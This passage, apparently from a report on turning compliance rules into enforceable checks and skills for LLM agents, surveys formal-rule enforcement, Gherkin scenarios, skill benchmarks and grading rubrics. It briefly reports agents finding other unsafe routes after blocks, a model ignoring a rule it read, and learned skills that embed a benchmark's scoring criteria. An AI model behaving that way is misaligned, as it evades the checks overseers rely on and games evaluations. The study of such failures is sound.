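### Which parts of the ownership rule software can enforce

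The script in the ownership skill is not yet an enforced check. It calculates correctly when the agent runs it, but the agent can skip it and guess. To enforce the calculation, an engineer has to make the harness run it on every file and reject a recommendation that conflicts with the result. The rule then divides roughly as follows:

| Part of the rule | What software can enforce | What stays a judgment |
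|---|---|---|
| Calculation and threshold | Multiply and add the recorded percentages; list everyone at 25% or more | Whether the bank should use a lower figure for risky clients |
| Documents | Refuse to clear a file if any link lacks a document | Whether a document is genuine and proves the link |
| Control of the board | Refuse to clear a file until someone has answered the question | Whether a shareholder agreement really gives control |
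| Stop condition | Block a risk rating while a required field is empty | Whether an odd but complete structure has a believable purpose |

Even the calculation relies on the model to read the percentages. If the model misreads 60% as 16% on a scanned register, the software will calculate 8% and leave the owner off the list. The bank could require a second, independent reading or have an analyst confirm figures from poor scans.

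The judgments in the right-hand column can remain instructions for the model, with a person reviewing the result, or go straight to a person. An officer may let the agent summarise a shareholder agreement but personally decide who controls the company. The software can hold the file until the officer has recorded an answer.

*ClinAgent* (Yan, 2026) applies a similar division to clinical trial programming, where a missed error can distort a submission to a regulator. One of the system's skills reviews statistical software logs. Fixed patterns find and classify the errors and warnings, and the model then writes a summary for the programmer. In the test logs, the patterns found the one error and all seven warnings, with no false alarms. Yan cautions that results from such a small sample are best read as upper limits.

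### Having a model write the formal rules

Software can't enforce an English sentence until someone translates it into code or a formal rule. MYCIN's experts relied on knowledge engineers to do this. A language model can now attempt the translation in seconds, and Kamath and colleagues tested how well one did it.

Their system, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order and content of an agent's actions. Under one rule for the shop, the agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates each rule into logic. Whenever the model starts to generate an action, a solver checks whether that action, together with the agent's earlier actions, would break a rule. If so, Agent-C rejects it and has the model generate another.

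Kamath and colleagues first wrote the shop's rules by hand. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy in plain English and had it write the rules instead. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through the ordinary shop tasks under each set:

| Rules for Qwen3-8B | Kept to the policy | Completed the task within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only, no enforcement | 23.48% | 11.30% |
| Enforced rules written by hand | 100% | 42.11% |
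| Enforced rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 42.11% |

Enforcing the rules made a very large difference, and the rules Sonnet 4.5 wrote did as well as the human-written ones. The agent still failed more than half the tasks, since a rule can stop a wrong refund but can't make a weak model competent. Sonnet 4.5's rules included extra checks. Given the equal scores, these evidently did no harm on the benchmark's tasks, but they might block legitimate actions on others.

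The shop's policy was also unusually easy to translate because it already stated what the agent must do and in what order. The ownership rule took that form only after the officer had defined "unclear", chosen a calculation and listed the exceptions. Sonnet 4.5 did the last stage of the work, translating precise English into a formal rule.

Other results are much less encouraging. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. This task was probably harder than writing Agent-C's rules, which concern a short list of known tools, because the planning language requires a description of all the relevant objects, actions and effects. Complexity also mattered in Yan's evaluation, where a model drafted specifications for deriving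 the variables in a trial's datasets and got 72.1% right overall, but over 96% in simple areas and under 55% in complex ones. An officer could therefore expect a reliable draft of the 25% threshold and a much less reliable one of Article 54.

Dantas and colleagues also describe another τ-bench study, in which software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Agent-C improved task completion in the shop, perhaps partly because it has the model look for a permitted alternative immediately. The review gives most of the field's main claims its lowest certainty rating, so neither result reliably predicts what would happen in a bank. The study suggests pairing each block with an instruction about what to do next. For example, an agent that can't clear a file without a register should be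 told to ask for the register or refer the file.

### Turning law into readable scenarios

A formal rule need not look like code. *Gherkin*, a notation that software teams use to describe how a system should behave, consists of short scenarios in everyday words. Each gives a starting situation, an event and the required result. The first ownership test case would read:

> **Given** a person owns 60% of Alder Holdings
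> **And** Alder Holdings owns 50% of the client
> **When** the agent calculates the person's share of the client
> **Then** the share is 30%
> **And** the agent asks for proof of identity

Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025), in *From Law to Gherkin*, asked two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, to write such scenarios from 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety rules. Each model wrote one specification per provision, for a total of 60. Ten students from software-related programmes at the University of Ottawa, all familiar with Gherkin, each assessed 12, so every specification had two raters.

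The students made 120 assessments. They gave the specifications one of the top two of five grades for clarity in all of them, for relevance in 95% and for completeness in 94%. In 92%, they thought the draft would save at least significant time, although nobody timed the work. The ratings did not differ reliably between the two models.

The written comments were more critical. Of 105 comments, 64 pointed out possible faults. The most common were invented content (16 comments), scenarios that mixed several purposes (14) and missing clauses (13). One provision requires an inspector to calculate the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The model wrote a scenario in which the system does not record any measurement until the liquid reaches 20 °C. Both students who read it objected, and one explained that adjusting the volume by calculation made more sense. For a provision on imported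 food, the model left out the bilingual wording required on the label, "Imported by" and "importé par".

Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most dangerous fault. A reader may notice a warning message that the law never mentions, but is less likely to notice that a clause is missing. If the scenarios omit a clause, a system built from them could pass all its tests and still break the law.

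The high ratings warrant some caution because the students were not food-safety specialists and had no approved answers to compare with the drafts. The study shows that readers can spot some serious mistakes in this format, since neither student needed to read code to see what was wrong with the 20 °C scenario. It does not show whether a food inspector who does not know Gherkin would do better because they know the law, or worse because the notation is new to them.

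### Starting from an expert's ontology or decision tree

Some designers ask the expert to describe the whole field in a structured way before anyone writes rules. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, begins with an *ontology*, a formal account of the things in a field, what happens to them and how they relate. One of Sterling's two worked examples is medical billing, where the central thing is the patient.

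The expert builds the ontology from a general template, Basic Formal Ontology. A language model then lists every process and the data it needs, groups processes that need similar data, and turns each group into a role for an agent or a person. The model also derives the rules from the policies and preconditions in the ontology. When the system runs, the agents can only propose changes. A central program accepts changes that break no rule and records every decision in a log that nobody can edit.

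The central program prevents mistakes that no single agent could detect. Suppose a system has a budget of $100,000, and one agent requests $45,000 while another requests $60,000. Each request is within the budget, but together they exceed it. The central program calculates the total and rejects the second request. Similarly, two agents in a bank might each record a 15% holding for the same person without detecting that the total is 30%.

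Sterling proves mathematically that, under the design's assumptions, the program preserves its rules whatever the agents propose. The proof does not cover the quality of the rules, and Sterling acknowledges that the system will enforce a badly specified rule like any other. If the officer's ontology had no category for control without shares, the bank would overlook the people who exercise such control, even though its records would be complete.

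Sterling has a person create the ontology because studies have found that models are worse than people at creating one, though better at reasoning over an existing one. The expert must therefore learn a demanding formal method, with its own distinctions between things, processes and roles. MYCIN's builders thought sorting a field into concepts was the hardest part of their work, and a compliance officer may well need an engineer's help with it.

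A *decision tree* is easier to follow. Vanderbilt Law's *Converting Regulations into AI Agents* reports a lecture by John Nay, the founder of norm.ai, on how lawyers use a tool that requires no programming to break a regulation into a tree of questions. The system works through the tree to decide whether a document or action complies. When a question involves a standard too subtle for ordinary code, the system calls a language model that the lawyers have given guidance in advance. Nay aims to avoid the usual step of translating an expert's knowledge for a software engineer.

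For the new client, the first question in the tree might be whether every chain ends in a natural person, the second whether anyone reaches 25%, and the third whether anyone has control by other means. Software can answer the second from the recorded figures, while the third would go to a model or an analyst. An officer who disagrees with an outcome can find the question that produced it, which is harder with a page of prose instructions. The model's answer to a question can still vary, even though the order of the questions is fixed.

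Both accounts come from the systems' designers, and neither compares the results with those of an ordinary written skill or an unaided professional. Such designs and demonstrations show that the systems can be built, but not that they improve results. For example, Sterling's code shows that a model can turn an expert's ontology into a working system, but a trial on real billing files would be needed to find out whether that system catches more violations.

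### How an expert can confirm a rule without reading code

All of these methods face the same difficulty. The expert who knows what a rule should mean can't read the formal version, and the engineer who can read it doesn't know whether it is right. In many programming languages, `share > 0.25` covers people with more than 25%, and `share >= 0.25` also covers people with exactly 25%. The two look almost the same, but only one matches Article 52. Model-written rules make this worse because, as Dantas and colleagues note, they usually follow the grammar of the formal language even when their meaning is wrong. A wrong rule can therefore run without an error message, giving the officer no reason to suspect it.

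Readable scenarios partly solve the problem because an officer can confirm that a 60% share of a 50% shareholder amounts to 30%, and can object if the next line tells the agent to clear the file. However, a programmer or a model still has to write the code that connects each line of a scenario to the real system, and that code can be wrong even when the scenario is right. If the rule on trusts had been left out, the officer would not find out by reading only the scenarios, so they also have to go through the original policy clause by clause and check which scenario covers each one.

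Test cases avoid the problem of notation because the officer judges outcomes and never has to see the rule. But they can miss errors. A rule with `>` in place of `>=` passes all four ownership tests, and so does a rule that doesn't add separate chains together. An advantage of formal rules over prose is that an engineer can have software search for files on which two versions of a rule disagree, then put one of them to the officer as an ordinary question: "This person owns exactly 25%. Do we verify?" The officer's answer decides between the two versions and becomes a fifth test case.

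*Back-translation* means turning the formal rule back into English for the expert to compare with the original. MYCIN did this mechanically, so the English always matched the stored rule. A language model may write "owns at least a quarter" for either version of the threshold, because such rules are usually worded that way. This is more likely if the model is given the officer's original wording, so the bank should use a separate model that is given only the formal rule. Neither the Agent-C experiment nor the food-safety study tested whether experts catch errors this way.

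A bank can combine the methods, since they miss different errors. Back-translation may reveal a missing exception that no test case covers, and a test at exactly 25% will catch a wrong symbol that the translation hides. An engineer should still read the code, and the officer should sign off the policy, the test cases and their outcomes rather than a formula that he or she can't check.

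## Benchmark tests of instructions written by people

A compliance officer can confirm every rule in a skill without knowing whether the skill improves an agent's work. Several benchmarks test this on a large scale by giving agents the same tasks with and without a skill, though they mostly use skills written by people who can program and tasks that software can mark.

### How SkillsBench tests a skill

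*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, from seismology to office work. Each task has data files, written instructions, one or more skills, and automatic tests that pass or fail the result. Each of the 18 systems tested, a model combined with a harness, attempted every task three times without the skills and three times with them, for a total of 9,396 runs.

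The tasks came from 400 candidates submitted by 142 contributors. Contributors had to package each task for an isolated computing environment, supply a reference solution, program the tests and submit everything as a pull request, which is how programmers propose changes to shared code. Li and colleagues do not give the contributors' occupations, but most must have been comfortable with code. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about instructions written by technical people than about those written by a compliance officer who doesn't program.

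The organisers required each skill to cover a whole class of problems so that it couldn't serve as an answer key. They rejected skills that contained file names, constants or commands from the solution. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to find the right one from its description.

The organisers also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills of above-average quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on the organisers' own 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in public collections. The results therefore show the effect of good skills on tasks where skills make a difference. A hastily written skill for a routine task would probably help less.

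### How much the skills helped

With skills, the average pass rate rose 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 systems improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The table shows six of them, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
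| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 in OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 | 25.5% |

*Normalized gain* allows for the fact that a system with a high score has less room to improve. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the skills covered:

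g = (with − without) / (1 − without)

The average pass rates give g = (0.505 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.166 / 0.661, about 25.1%. Li and colleagues report 25.5% because they calculated g for each system and then averaged the 18 results, which weights the systems differently. For example, GPT-5.5 in OpenHands and MiniMax M2.7 have normalized gains of 32.6% and 20.5%, which average 26.5%. If we average their pass rates first, the average rises from 34.8% to 51.1%, a normalized gain of 25.0%.

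The size of the gain depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 started from almost the same score in both harnesses but gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and only 11.1 in OpenHands. A bank that changes its harness should therefore rerun its test cases, even if the model and the skill stay the same.

With skills, the average pass rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3% on nine finance and economics tasks, and from 40.5% to 53.0% on 14 office tasks. The finance and economics score was the lowest of any field with skills. Natural science gained the most, at 28.8 points, and mathematics the least, at 9.7.

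More than half of the finance gain came from one task, analysing hedge funds' holdings from their quarterly filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). No system passed it without the skill, and 68.5% of runs passed with it. The skill explained how to query the SEC's database, how the filings are laid out and how to compare quarters. The other eight finance tasks gained about seven percentage points on average.

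An early version of SkillsBench reported a much larger gain in healthcare. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) says that version had 86 tasks in 11 fields. The current version has no healthcare category, although natural science includes some medical analysis, so the old figure is mainly of historical interest.

### What makes a skill help or harm

The most useful skills supplied a specific method or detail that the agent would otherwise have got wrong. One task was to use river flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised with simple thresholds or unsuitable statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency and gave the exact function calls, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. Other successful skills provided a tested script, named the right data source or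 stated the required file format.

Longer skills did not do better:

| Length of the skill text | Tasks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 0.7 |

Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. Li and colleagues suggest that additional material takes up the agent's attention or gives it conflicting guidance. This is plausible, but they did not compare short and long versions of the same skill. Tasks that need a long manual may be harder to help with, and the longest category has only five tasks. A compliance officer could check this by cutting a skill to half its length and rerunning the test cases.

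On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skills. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer passes in 54 runs, so some of these results may be chance. But when Li and colleagues compared individual runs, they found recurring problems. Some skills prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked. Others replaced a good approach that the agent would have chosen itself, or directed the agent to specialised software whose errors it could not fix. The researchers advise stating when a procedure does not apply and giving a simpler alternative. For instance, a skill for tracing ownership through chains of companies might tell the agent to skip the tracing when one person owns the client outright.

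### Tests in finance and medicine

Bek and colleagues measured the effects of a skill's written guidance and its scripts separately, which SkillsBench does not do. They tested eight models on 12 kinds of investment task, such as building a portfolio, checking it against a client's limits and extracting figures from company accounts. They wrote the skills themselves and gave the models the documents, the software tools, both or neither. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

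| What the agent had | All tasks | Identifying risks | Stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.366 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Documents only | 0.422 | 0.382 | 0.086 |
| Tools only | 0.561 | 0.029 | 0.469 |
| Complete skill | 0.528 | 0.332 | 0.281 |

Across all the tasks, the documents added 5.6 points on a 100-point scale and the tools added 19.5. The complete skill did slightly worse than the tools alone, probably because each agent had only 12 turns and spent some of them reading. The agents also accessed the tools differently in the two conditions.

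Identifying risks was the clearest apparent success for written knowledge, but most of the gain came from telling the agent which words to use. The marking program accepted only four exact labels for the risks, and the document listed them. Bek and colleagues later corrected the marking of this and two other tasks and recalculated the results for the six models that had run without serious technical failures. The complete skill's gain on identifying risks fell from 37.6 points to 7.9. A bank may well want its agent to use the bank's own names for risks, but using the right names is a much smaller achievement than judging the risks better.

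*MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use the skills available to them in medical tasks, such as calculating clinical scores and screening studies for an evidence review. Nine models in two harnesses averaged 19.4% without a skill and 38.4% when they could choose whether to use one. When prompted to read the skill and carry out its steps, they reached 82.3%. A general reminder to use relevant skills raised the score only to 46.7%.

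The gap is partly due to how Hua and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept most tasks only if an agent had failed on its own and passed when told to use the skill. The runs still show how agents fail. In Claude Code, the agents opened the skill in only 12% of runs, compared with 65% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Agents that opened the skill did not always follow it. One model read the skill's rule for a calculation used to interpret blood chemistry, called it "unambiguous", and then used the formula it remembered instead.

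Hua and colleagues also had a model rewrite some of the skills after comparing failed runs with successful ones. Rewriting only the short description produced about 85% of the improvement gained by rewriting both the description and the instructions. If a skill seems to have no effect, an officer should therefore check whether the agent opened it before revising the instructions.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), skills raised agents' scores for following instructions by 30.3 points in security and compliance, and from 45.2% to 67.0% in finance. The security and compliance skills contained checklists, exact commands and report formats. These scores are weak evidence about professional judgment, because an agent can follow a checklist perfectly and still reach a conclusion that a compliance officer would reject.

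There appears to be no equivalent public test for audit or bank compliance work. The investment and medical benchmarks also did not compare instructions written by practising professionals with instructions written by developers, which is the comparison a bank would most want.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

The officer would not need to write a skill if a model could write an equally good one. Li and colleagues tested whether models could do this on three systems. An agent inspected the task and wrote a skill, but was told not to solve the task. A new session then attempted the task with that skill.

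| System | No skill | Skill written by the agent | Skill written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skill. Bad advice in those skills explains some of the drop. For a task involving a 3D scan, one agent wrote a skill that treated the measurements as millimetres and converted them, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill included a specific warning against that assumption.

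But the test's design also contributed to the result. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never looked at the new skill in the second session. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the run before the agent produced an answer. The result is good evidence against asking a model for a skill and using it unchecked, but it does not show that models can't write useful instructions.

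Bek and colleagues found that skills the agents wrote for themselves had almost no effect, adding 0.5 points. In a smaller follow-up, these skills added 3.9 points, and agents scored 6.6 points higher with human-written documents than with their own.

Agents do better when they write a skill after attempting the task. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a usable run into a skill, tests it where possible and revises it if it fails. On 75 SkillsBench tasks, the system scored 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with its own and 59.7% with human-written ones. It produced skills for only 47 of the tasks, and the other 28 counted as zero in the 53.4% score. On those 47 tasks, it scored 85.2% with its own skills and 81.2% with human-written ones.

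The published averages imply that, on the 28 tasks without a skill, the system scored zero without help and about 24% with human-written skills. An agent that learns from its own successes has little to learn from on tasks it can't do, and the human-written skills supplied something it lacked on these tasks.

Lin and colleagues also used SkillLearnBench, a benchmark of 20 kinds of task in 100 versions, designed so that success depends on having a skill. Their system scored 43% without skills, 48% with its own and 72% with human-written ones. Running the same model, Codex gained 1 point from its own skills and 29 from human-written ones, while Claude Code gained 4 and 30.

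### What Skill^∞ learns from

In October 2026 an automatic method overtook the human-written skills on SkillsBench. *Skill^∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model GPT-6 Luna in Codex had a pass rate of 60.7% with the automatic method on 83 of the tasks, against 56.4% with human-written skills and 45.5% with no skills.

The method starts with a skill that contains only general advice and improves it on a training version of the task:

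1. An agent attempts the training task with the current skill.
2. A second agent reads the record of the attempt, the task's tests and its reference solution, and works out what the skill should have said.
3. The second agent writes one or two revised skills and predicts what each change will achieve.
4. The system scores the revisions, and a separate reviewer rejects any that make no real change or that the agent never opens.
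5. The second agent chooses a version and either stops or starts again, with a limit of four revisions in all.

The second agent's procedure is also a skill, which the system had improved beforehand in the same way. Without that improvement, the method scored 55.9%, about the same as the human-written skills.

In one task, exporting the parts of a 3D scene as separate files, the new knowledge came from the program that had generated the correct answers. The first agent exported the individual shapes correctly but failed a test on the combined ones. The second agent read the program and found that each shape belonged to the nearest named group and that the coordinates had to refer to the whole scene. It added both rules to the skill, with a script to apply them, and the first agent then passed all five final runs.

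A person had therefore already supplied the expertise, as tests and a reference solution, and the method turned it into instructions. Suppose a bank gave this method the rule on company ownership. A test case in which a 20% shareholder can appoint most of the board might lead it to add an exception, because control matters as well as shares. If the officer had left that case out, nothing in the tests would have prompted the exception. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only fields where software can score the results reliably.

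Skills learned from tests can also suit the test better than they suit professional work. *GRASP* (2026), which describes another automatic method, prints a skill the method learned for checking opioid prescriptions. The skill reads like a clinical rule but contains the benchmark's own drug codes and scoring criteria. The paper warns readers not to mistake such skills for draft clinical rules.

Skill^∞'s lead over human-written skills is also less secure in the fields closest to regulated work. In finance, Skill^∞ scored 26.7%, below both the human-written skills (37.8%) and no skill (28.9%). Each of the nine tasks was run five times, so those scores represent 12, 17 and 13 passes out of 45, and the order could easily change. It did change with another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, where Skill^∞ led by 40.0% to 37.8%. In office work, Skill^∞ and the human-written skills tied at 70.0%, barely above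 the 68.6% without a skill.

Whether automatic or human-written skills score higher can depend on the system. An earlier paper, *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reported 56.8% for its automatic method and 43.6% for human-written skills, using Claude Opus 4.6. When Tao and colleagues ran the same method with GPT-6 Luna, it scored 54.5%, slightly below the human-written skills in their test.

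The comparison is also uneven, because the automatic methods used each task's tests to tailor a skill to it, while SkillsBench required its human authors to write for a whole class of tasks. A fairer comparison would show the human authors the same failed runs and let them revise. For now, there is less reason to have an expert write every sentence of a skill, but as much reason as before to have an expert decide which answers are right, because the most successful automatic method depends on those decisions.

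### Work that a pass or fail test leaves out

SkillsBench includes some tasks that resemble work at a bank or law firm, such as detecting invoice fraud and filling in a court form, but none involves checking a new bank client, auditing a company's accounts or drafting a clinical note. Most of the tasks also stand alone, whereas professional work tends to pass through several stages.

Bek and colleagues had GPT-4.1 carry out nine investment tasks in sequence, from reading a client's written limits to adjusting the finished portfolio. Every portfolio met the client's limits when each stage received correct inputs, but none of the 33 portfolios did when the agent had to rely on its own earlier work. The agent had recorded the limits in the wrong form at the first stage, and the software that built the portfolio dropped several of them without warning. The later risk checks all scored perfectly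 because they compared the portfolio with the faulty record. The test covered only one model and one client's limits, so it does not show how common the problem is, but it suggests that a firm should check the final result against the client's original document even if every stage has passed its own tests.

A harder problem is that automatic tests need an answer that everyone accepts. Even the answer to the 3D scan question turned out to be debatable. Ten days after the runs, the organisers changed its test to also accept measurements in millimetres, which had counted as a serious mistake. Two experienced compliance officers could disagree far more deeply, both with good reasons, about whether a client's account of its wealth is plausible. SkillsBench excludes such questions because it admits only tasks that software can mark the same way every time. To test a skill for that kind of work,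 professionals have to assess the agent's reasoning themselves or write a rubric for someone else to apply.

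## Supplying judgment through examples, grades and scoring criteria

A compliance officer writes less when marking examples of an agent's work and giving reasons than when writing a procedure. A model can then apply the resulting rubric to thousands more answers. However, the officer's standards may shift while marking, and a colleague may mark the same answer differently.

### What people leave out of instructions

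People writing instructions tend to omit much of what the model needs. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people without AI expertise a tool for designing a chatbot through *prompts*, the written instructions that a model receives. Participants tried changes opportunistically instead of testing them systematically. They also often overestimated the model because prompting resembles a conversation with a person, according to the summary of the study in *Visual Text Mining with Progressive Taxonomy Construction for Environmental Studies* (2025). Models now infer much more of what a user means, but they still can't infer a limit that only the officer knows.

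Researchers disagree about whether people who write prompts mainly lack the right terms or leave out necessary information. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) suggests that clinicians and lawyers know exactly what good output looks like but lack the vocabulary to specify it, though the paper did not measure this. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations on beginners who were asking models to write code, and found that missing information mattered more than missing technical terms. If the same is true of professionals, a compliance officer would benefit more from a reminder of what to include, such as trusts, than from a course in prompt writing.

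Programmers leave things out of prompts too. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers wrote clear prompts but often omitted constraints, unusual cases and context. After an hour with an AI tutor, their average prompt-quality score rose from 63.0 to 71.7. The scoring model used the same set-up as part of the tutor, so some of the gain may have come from learning what that model scores highly.

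Marked cases give people approved answers to compare with. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), which reviews later research, reports that people without such answers revise their prompts blindly and lose track of what worked.

### From marked cases to a rubric

Suppose that a bank's agent writes a short assessment of where each new client's money came from. The bank could build a rubric for these assessments as follows:

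1. The bank collects old client files, both ordinary and unusual, and runs the agent on them.
2. Compliance officers mark each assessment separately and write down their reasons.
3. An engineer or a model groups the reasons into criteria, and the officers give each criterion a weight.
4. A model marks a fresh batch by those criteria, and the officers mark the same batch without seeing the model's marks.
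5. The officers examine every disagreement, correct the criterion or their own mark, and repeat the test on new cases.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes how to choose test cases for an assistant in clinical research software. Experts pair typical questions with reference answers or with facts that any correct answer must contain. If a user asks when a patient's next visit is due, the test checks for the right range of dates, so differently worded answers can pass. Zhou also includes requests the assistant should refuse, such as a request for a diagnosis, and pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as the patient's age or ethnicity. The team reruns a fixed subset of these tests whenever it changes the model, the prompts, the search method or the main documents. *Botender* (2025) describes a tool that generates test cases to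 expose common faults in prompts written by people without AI expertise.

The third step can go wrong if the engineer misreads the reasons behind the marks. The system in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) looks for what answers with the same mark have in common and what distinguishes them from answers with other marks. An officer who rejected five offshore trusts because their deeds were missing could use the same approach by adding an accepted offshore trust with its deed in the file. This would show the engineer that the address was not the problem.

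For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 finance and legal professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions. Each criterion had to cover a single point, be either true or false of an answer, and contain everything needed to mark it. The professionals placed each criterion on a six-level scale, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chose a weight between 10 and −10 that fell within that level. A second expert reviewed and edited the work. When independent experts later checked the criteria, the agreement rate on their validity was 93.9%.

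### Scoring one answer

Suppose a client says that $4 million came from the sale of a family business, but the sale contract in the file is for only $1.5 million. The agent spots the gap, accepts the client's own letter as proof of the rest and recommends a closer look at the client. An officer's rubric might score the assessment like this:

| Criterion | Weight | True of this answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
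| Points out that the contract covers only $1.5 million of the $4 million | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Asks for documents to prove the other $2.5 million | 8 | No | 0 |
| Names the document behind each figure | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives its recommendation in the first sentence | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Accepts the client's own letter as proof | −7 | Yes | −7 |
| Recommends clearing the client now | −10 | No | 0 |

The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive weights: (10 + 5 + 2 − 7) / (10 + 8 + 5 + 2) = 10/25, or 40%.

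Another assessment might meet all four positive criteria but recommend clearing the client before the missing documents arrive. It would score (25 − 10)/25, or 60%, although the officer would consider it much worse. No weight on the scale is large enough to prevent this, so the bank should make the last criterion an automatic fail for the whole answer.

Some medical benchmarks also give credit only for work that meets a set standard. *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives an answer no credit unless it meets a minimum number of its 30 criteria, which physicians helped to set. PhysicianBench, which tests agents on electronic health records, counts a case as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

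*GAPS* (2025) objects that experts set such weights without clearly explaining why one point matters more than another. It proposes generating criteria from published medical guidelines. Guidelines would make the criteria easier to defend, but they don't contain a bank's unwritten practice, which is often the reason for consulting the officers. The officers could partly answer the objection by justifying each large weight in a sentence.

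### Measuring agreement

Before a model takes over the marking, the bank has to know whether it marks as the officers do. Suppose an officer and a model each decide whether 100 assessments meet one criterion:

| | Model: met | Model: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Officer: met | 82 | 8 |
| Officer: not met | 8 | 2 |

Their *raw agreement* is 84%, the share of assessments on which they gave the same mark. However, both gave the mark "met" 90% of the time. Two graders who did so at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the assessments. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

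κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A grader that marked every assessment "met" would have a raw agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0. The bank should also look at the table, which shows the model caught only two of the ten assessments the officer failed.

The gap between the two measures can be large in practice. When Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, had three models sort medical criteria into types, the models' raw agreement was 80%. Chance alone would have produced 65%, so kappa was only 0.43. (They used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders.)

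Medical benchmarks often report *macro-F1* instead. For each mark, F1 is twice the number of cases in which both graders gave that mark, divided by the total number of times the two graders gave it. In the bank's example, F1 is 2 × 82 / 180 = 0.91 for "met" and 2 × 2 / 20 = 0.20 for "not met". Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.56, so the rare failures count as much as the common passes.

### How criteria change once experts see outputs

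Officers may not know all their criteria until they start grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people needed criteria to grade outputs but had to do some grading to discover what their criteria were. In what the paper calls *criteria drift*, participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model produced. For example, two participants initially wanted every name in a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing the results they accepted most of the names being proper nouns.

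Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models. Each wrote criteria for three tasks in one of the two fields, then read three outputs for each task and revised the list. (The models covered both fields.)

The experts' criteria were the most specific. For a question about breakfast, one dietitian required cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted a list of every ingredient, and a model-written criterion required a "detailed assessment" of the added sugar. In general, lay users focused more on layout and plain language, while the models' criteria mostly restated the task. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had minimal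 instructions, so current ones would probably write better criteria.

Reading outputs changed what the experts asked for. Beforehand, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria requiring follow-up questions to the patient and none about whether the answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they added or revised an average of 0.6 criteria about follow-up questions and 4.2 about ease of understanding. Some additions corrected serious faults. For example, one dietitian ruled out two diets that an output had recommended and the models had not flagged. But all the groups also wrote criteria that simply described features of the outputs, such as bulleted lists. Experts should therefore write a first list before they see any outputs, so that a fluent answer does not shape the criteria used to judge it.

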